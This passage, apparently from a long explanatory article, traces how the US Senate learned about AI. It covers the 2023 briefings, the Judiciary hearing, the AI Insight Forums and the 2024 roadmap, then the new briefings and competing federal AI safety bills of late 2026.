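The moderator also had some connection to the Senate through her university. According to Rounds's news release about her role, he had helped the university finalise an agreement with the Army's cyber command in June, and the Senate's defence bill contained language to help institutions like it work with the Pentagon.

None of this was hidden or improper. Agencies routinely tell Congress what they could do with more money, and senators know it. There is also a good case for hearing from government scientists, who don't sell AI products and understand uses of the technology, such as weapons simulation, that few outsiders can see. Anyone can read the laboratories' report and check its technical claims. Stevens also volunteered that someone else should probably handle regulation, which would be surprising if he only wanted to expand his own organisation.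 Most of the other possible speakers had interests too, since companies want favourable rules and professors want grants.

But the panel was badly placed to explain what a big AI programme would displace. At the advisory committee's September meeting, one member, Edward Seidel, worried that the rush to AI had left traditional simulation and modelling without support. An official replied that funding needed a balanced strategy, but that Congress had shown interest in investing heavily in AI. Senators would have learned something from hearing about this trade-off. An auditor from the Government Accountability Office, which checks federal programmes for Congress and has no laboratories to fund, could have raised it.

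Some senators were sympathetic to the request. In July 2024, Manchin and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, introduced a bill to expand AI work at the Energy Department's laboratories, as reported in MeriTalk's *New Senate Bill Aims to Advance AI at Energy Dept*. Two months earlier, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's roadmap had called for much more federal spending on AI research.

### The public hearing a day earlier

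On the afternoon of 25 July, Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on AI with a very different emphasis. Schumer praised it that day in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks on Progress on Senate Appropriations Bills* as part of the Senate's wider work on AI. The Judiciary Committee's record lists five senators as present. The three witnesses testified under oath.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, focused on biological weapons. Some steps in making them require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, which helps to keep people safe. Anthropic had spent six months studying the risk with biosecurity experts and found that existing AI tools could fill in some of these steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". In what he presented as an extrapolation, Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI systems would fill in all of them within two to three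 years.

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of neural networks, said that he and other leading researchers now thought human-level AI could arrive within a few years or decades. Many had previously thought it was decades or even centuries away. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, worried about keeping control of such systems. Engineers can write down the goal of a social media algorithm, such as getting more clicks, even if it is a bad goal, but with large language models, he said, "we don't even know what their objectives are". The models learn by imitating people and may pick up human goals as a result.

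Hawley asked each witness what Congress should do right now, and Gibson Dunn's *Senate Judiciary Committee Seeks Guidance on Effective AI Regulation* (2023) summarises the answers. Russell wanted a federal agency and a power to take systems off the market if they behaved unacceptably. Bengio wanted at least as much spent on making AI safe as on making it more capable. Amodei wanted compulsory testing and auditing, but did not mind whether a new or existing agency enforced them.

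Both panels wanted public money, though the witnesses wanted it mainly for safety. Amodei asked Congress to fund the National AI Research Resource, which the NSF would lead, and research into how to test AI systems. Blumenthal opened the hearing by recalling that people in Connecticut kept calling AI "scary", and said he had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency that would also invest in research on countermeasures. He may have had some of this in mind when he spoke of "the need to invest" a day later.

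Hawley publicly asked Amodei, who had a financial interest in the subject, how much of Anthropic Google owned. Amodei agreed that press reports of a $300 million investment and a stake of at least 10 percent sounded "broadly correct". A senator may have asked Stevens equally pointed questions about the Energy Department's budget on 26 July, but any answers were not made public.

Hawley also asked whether the Senate would "actually act", after years of talk about regulating technology companies had produced no law. The House was another obstacle. On the day of the final briefing, Grisales reported in *Despite many briefings and hearings, lawmakers have a long way to go* that Speaker McCarthy was already resisting the idea of an agency to regulate AI.

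## From the briefings to the AI Insight Forums and after

On 21 June 2023, eight days after Torralba's lesson, Schumer announced the next stage of his plan in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He presented the SAFE Innovation Framework, a list of aims for AI policy, and promised a series of expert discussions in the autumn, the AI Insight Forums. Senators had attended only one of the three briefings by then, so the forums cannot have been a response to the briefings as a whole.

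### The SAFE Innovation Framework

Schumer put innovation first and called it the "north star". SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations and explainability. Security covered jobs as well as foreign adversaries. He compared AI to globalisation, which had probably increased wealth overall but eliminated tens of millions of jobs, and said that Congress had been far too slow to help the people who lost them. Under accountability he listed harms by companies, such as tracking children or exploiting people with addictions, and the use of artists' work without payment. Foundations meant democracy, especially elections, which fabricated footage might discredit "as early as next year".

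Schumer was most specific about explainability. He wanted Congress to require companies to tell users, in simple terms, why an AI system gave a particular answer and where the answer came from. He did not want to make companies reveal their algorithms, which he considered valuable intellectual property. Explaining an answer accurately is hard. A chatbot can easily write an explanation, but it generates that explanation the same way it generates any other text, so it may not match the calculation that produced the answer. Schumer admitted that the work was "very complicated" and asked experts and companies to find a solution.

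Most of Schumer's framework listed subjects and left the rules for later. On innovation, he mainly asked questions, such as whether federal intervention was necessary at all. A senator who wanted a licensing agency and one who opposed it could both support such a list, which helped hold a coalition together but didn't settle their disagreement.

Schumer argued for the forums by pointing to the limits of hearings. Each senator gets five minutes and often raises a different issue from the previous senator, so there is time for only a few exchanges before the subject changes, and witnesses mostly answer senators rather than each other. He wanted experts with opposing views to argue around one table and do "years of work in a matter of months". The committees would remain the "key drivers" of legislation, and he had asked their chairs the week before to look for areas where the parties could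 work together.

### How the forums compared with the briefings

The working group held nine forums between 13 September and 6 December 2023.

| | All-senators briefings | AI Insight Forums |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | A professor, then federal officials and researchers | More than 150 experts from companies, universities, unions and civil society |
| Purpose | To give senators background knowledge | To find policies on which people with different interests agreed |
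| Openness | Closed, and one session was classified | Closed, but with published guest lists and written statements |
| Senators' questions | Schumer described a "back-and-forth" at the classified session | The hosts moderated, and other senators could not ask questions at the first forum |
| Attendance | 59 or about 70 at the classified session, depending on who counted | More than 65 at the first forum, about 20 at the second |

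The opening forum was general. According to the roadmap of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, the other eight covered innovation; the workforce; high-impact uses; elections and democracy; privacy and liability; transparency, explainability and copyright; safeguarding against AI risks; and national security. In June, Schumer had listed ten topics and called the session on risks "guarding against doomsday scenarios".

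More than 65 senators attended the first forum, where the guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Sam Altman, according to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023). About 20 came to the second, on 24 October. In December, only two senators besides the four hosts attended any part of the forum on AI risks, and five besides the hosts attended the one on national security.

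Senators had less reason to attend the later forums, which had fewer celebrities and narrower subjects, and they could send staff in their place. As a result, most senators heard the famous executives but missed the specialists.

### Closed doors and barred questions

Elizabeth Warren, who attended the first forum, said that closed sessions for technology giants set a "terrible precedent" for making laws, and asked why even the press could not attend. The ban on questions was also hard to reconcile with Schumer's earlier complaint that hearings gave each senator only five minutes, because it left most senators at the first forum with no time at all.

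Some participants thought the forums worked. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected "a nothingburger" but said she learned a lot. Young was "frankly a little surprised" by how little the guests disagreed about the role of government. The four hosts later wrote that they had wanted a candid setting where experts could challenge one another. These are good reasons to think senators learned something, but they don't address Warren's objection to companies influencing legislation out of public view.

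The best-known result of the first forum was a show of hands. Schumer asked everyone whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and Fortune (2024) reported him saying afterwards that "every single person raised their hand". It was easy to say yes, especially in front of two-thirds of the Senate. Miller reports that the guests disagreed about the harder question of whether Congress should create a new agency or rely on existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A hearing would have left a transcript showing which guests supported which option.

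At the forum on AI risks, Schumer gave each of the 17 guests at most 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to a catastrophe caused by highly advanced AI. Stuart Russell, who had testified at Blumenthal's hearing in July, said afterwards that several people answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter. This is a serious charge, but here too outsiders can't check it without a record of the answers.

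The guests sometimes argued with each other, as Schumer had hoped. At the national security forum, technology executives asked the government to "make big bets on AI". Matthew Biggs, the president of a union of engineers and technical workers, replied that these bets involved billions of taxpayers' dollars and needed strict oversight. The federal research agencies on the July panel had been badly placed to raise this kind of objection. But Biggs was the only union leader among the 21 guests, and just two guests came from civil liberties groups.

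The forums dropped the senators' five-minute limit, but time was still short. The forum on high-impact uses had 16 guests and lasted two hours, which left at most an average of seven and a half minutes for each guest. Dominique Harrison, who worked on racial equity in technology, wanted to explain how lending algorithms can be unfair to communities of color, but had no chance to raise her hand again.

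The forums still left a much better public record than the briefings did. Guests could speak to reporters about what had happened, and the roadmap's appendix links to their written statements.

### The roadmap of May 2024

After the last forum, Rounds said that it was time for the committees "to actually step in". The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its roadmap for the committees five months later. The group assesses the briefings in one sentence, writing that they "made clear there is broad bipartisan interest in AI" and emphasised the need for further, well-informed discussion. Strong attendance from both parties supports the point about interest. The need for further discussion was less new, because Schumer had already announced the forums.

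The four senators' most definite recommendation in the roadmap was that Congress spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence, and reach that level as soon as possible. That was about 30 times the annual budget of the Energy Department's computing research programme.

The senators got the $32 billion figure from the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, not from the briefings. José-Marie Griffiths, who moderated the third briefing, had served on the commission, and its chair, Eric Schmidt, spoke at two of the forums.

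The spending list resembles what the July panel might have asked for. It includes the agencies that sent the main speakers: the Energy Department (for its laboratories), the NSF and DARPA. It also proposes emergency appropriations, which the Energy Department's own advisers had favoured. The panel may have helped the agencies' case, but the resemblance is weak evidence of that, because almost any list of federal AI research would include them.

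The roadmap was much vaguer on regulation. It mostly encouraged committees to "consider", "explore" or "develop" legislation. Schumer's position on explainability, for example, had softened. In June 2023 he had said Congress needed to require companies to explain their systems' answers. Eleven months later he and his colleagues encouraged committees to explore "if and when an explainability requirement may be necessary".

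Critics thought that the group had wasted the forums. One, in a collection of responses published by Tech Policy Press, complained of "deep giveaways for defense projects" and "superficial lip service" to civil rights, bias and accountability. This critic had hoped for both research money and protections for the people whom AI systems affect. The sum for spending was precise while the language on rules was vague, which supports the complaint.

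The document was vague for political reasons. Two Democrats and two Republicans had to agree on every line, and they had promised from the start not to take over the committees' work. Fortune called the recommendations the first comprehensive road map on the issue, but expected legislation to be hard to pass. A firmer document might have lost its Republican signatures, and committees would still have had to act on it. Even so, people had waited a year for Schumer's comprehensive legislation, and the document only listed things for other senators to consider.

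### Did the briefings lead to any bills?

The Senate passed its annual defence bill, which included provisions on AI, on 27 July 2023, the day after the last briefing. Schumer had already hoped for AI measures in the bill before any senator heard the officials. Earlier defence bills had also dealt with AI, and the one that Congress passed in 2018 created the national security commission on AI. The briefing may have made some senators readier to vote for the 2023 provisions, but no sponsor seems to have said publicly that it inspired one.

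The same is true of the CREATE AI Act, which Heinrich and Rounds introduced that month to set up the National AI Research Resource. A federal task force had published a detailed plan for the resource in January 2023, five months before Torralba's briefing. The NSF's director was on the July panel, so the session may have made other senators aware of the bill. The roadmap later urged Congress to pass it.

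A third bill has a slightly stronger link to the briefings. In October 2023 the four organisers of the briefings introduced the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act, which Miller describes as setting up a "bug bounty" programme, in which an organisation pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The bill also called for reports on data sharing, the regulation of AI in finance, and military uses of AI, which had been the subject of the classified session. But Rounds and Heinrich had already worked on military AI for years and could have had the idea without the briefings.

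### Two new briefings in September 2026

Three years later, alarm about AI led senators to ask for briefings again. In a Dear Colleague letter on 9 September 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, invited senators to a private briefing (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). He cited the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was taking the dangers seriously. Sanders scheduled the briefing for an hour on 16 September, with three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who had been a guest at the second Insight Forum; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

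The session seems to have taken place. *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026), an interview with Tegmark conducted three days after the planned date, refers to a bipartisan Senate briefing as a past event. Tegmark wanted an "FDA for AI", much as Gary Marcus had at the Altman hearing in 2023. It is unclear how many senators came.

Sanders's briefing was more of an argument than Torralba's introduction had been. In his letter he promised a discussion of "the extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity", and he had already proposed legislation to pause AI development. A week after the session, he and Greg Casar, a House Democrat from Texas, presented a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

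Schumer, by then the leader of the Democratic minority, asked for something closer to the July 2023 session. On 14 September he called for a classified briefing for all senators by senior officials of the Trump administration. *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China*, a report by the local news site FingerLakes1.com, (2026) sets out its three subjects:

- how the administration tests the most powerful AI models before release and judges severe risks;
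- what it is doing to keep advanced chips, chip-making equipment and other critical technology from China;
- how it plans to defend hospitals, water systems, energy grids, schools, elections and telecommunications against attacks that use AI.

Schumer's statement gave no date and did not name the officials he wanted. No report that the briefing took place seems to have appeared by early December, so it probably had not happened by then. A classified session could go unreported, but the one in 2023 got plenty of coverage.

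The two requests had different purposes. In 2023 Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule, his own party held the White House, and the officials came to teach. In 2026 he was asking an administration of the other party to account for its policies, including its unpublished framework for testing models. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the framework was still secret on 6 October, when two Democratic senators asked how much influence industry had over it. An administration has much less reason to agree to the second kind of briefing.

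The Senate still needed some basic teaching about AI. McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, found that Senate offices could use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the regulation debate.

### Federal AI bills in late 2026

The two Republicans in the old working group were now asking for more oversight. In September, Young warned that attacks using AI could target hospitals and electric grids, and pressed the White House to do more (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). In October, Rounds joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in urging the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). This call for mandates was firmer than most of the language Young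 and Rounds had signed in the roadmap. The change is more likely due to AI systems becoming much more capable over three years than to anything the two senators heard in 2023.

Congress was slower to move. In July 2023, Hawley had asked whether the Senate would "actually act". In September 2026, he was pressing congressional leaders for a vote on his AI bill with Blumenthal, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none had reached the House floor. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a safety bill. Their talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026),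 and Cruz ruled out committee action before the November election.

By 4 December there were three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
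| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies, binding safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Testing by independent organisations, without binding federal safety standards |

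Despite its name, the SAFE AI Act is separate from Schumer's SAFE framework. Most of it would take effect only 18 months after passage. All three proposals go well beyond the roadmap, and the MONITOR Act is close to the licensing that Altman had requested before the briefings began. None had become law, and Maloy was the only Republican behind any of them. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature and enough Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster.
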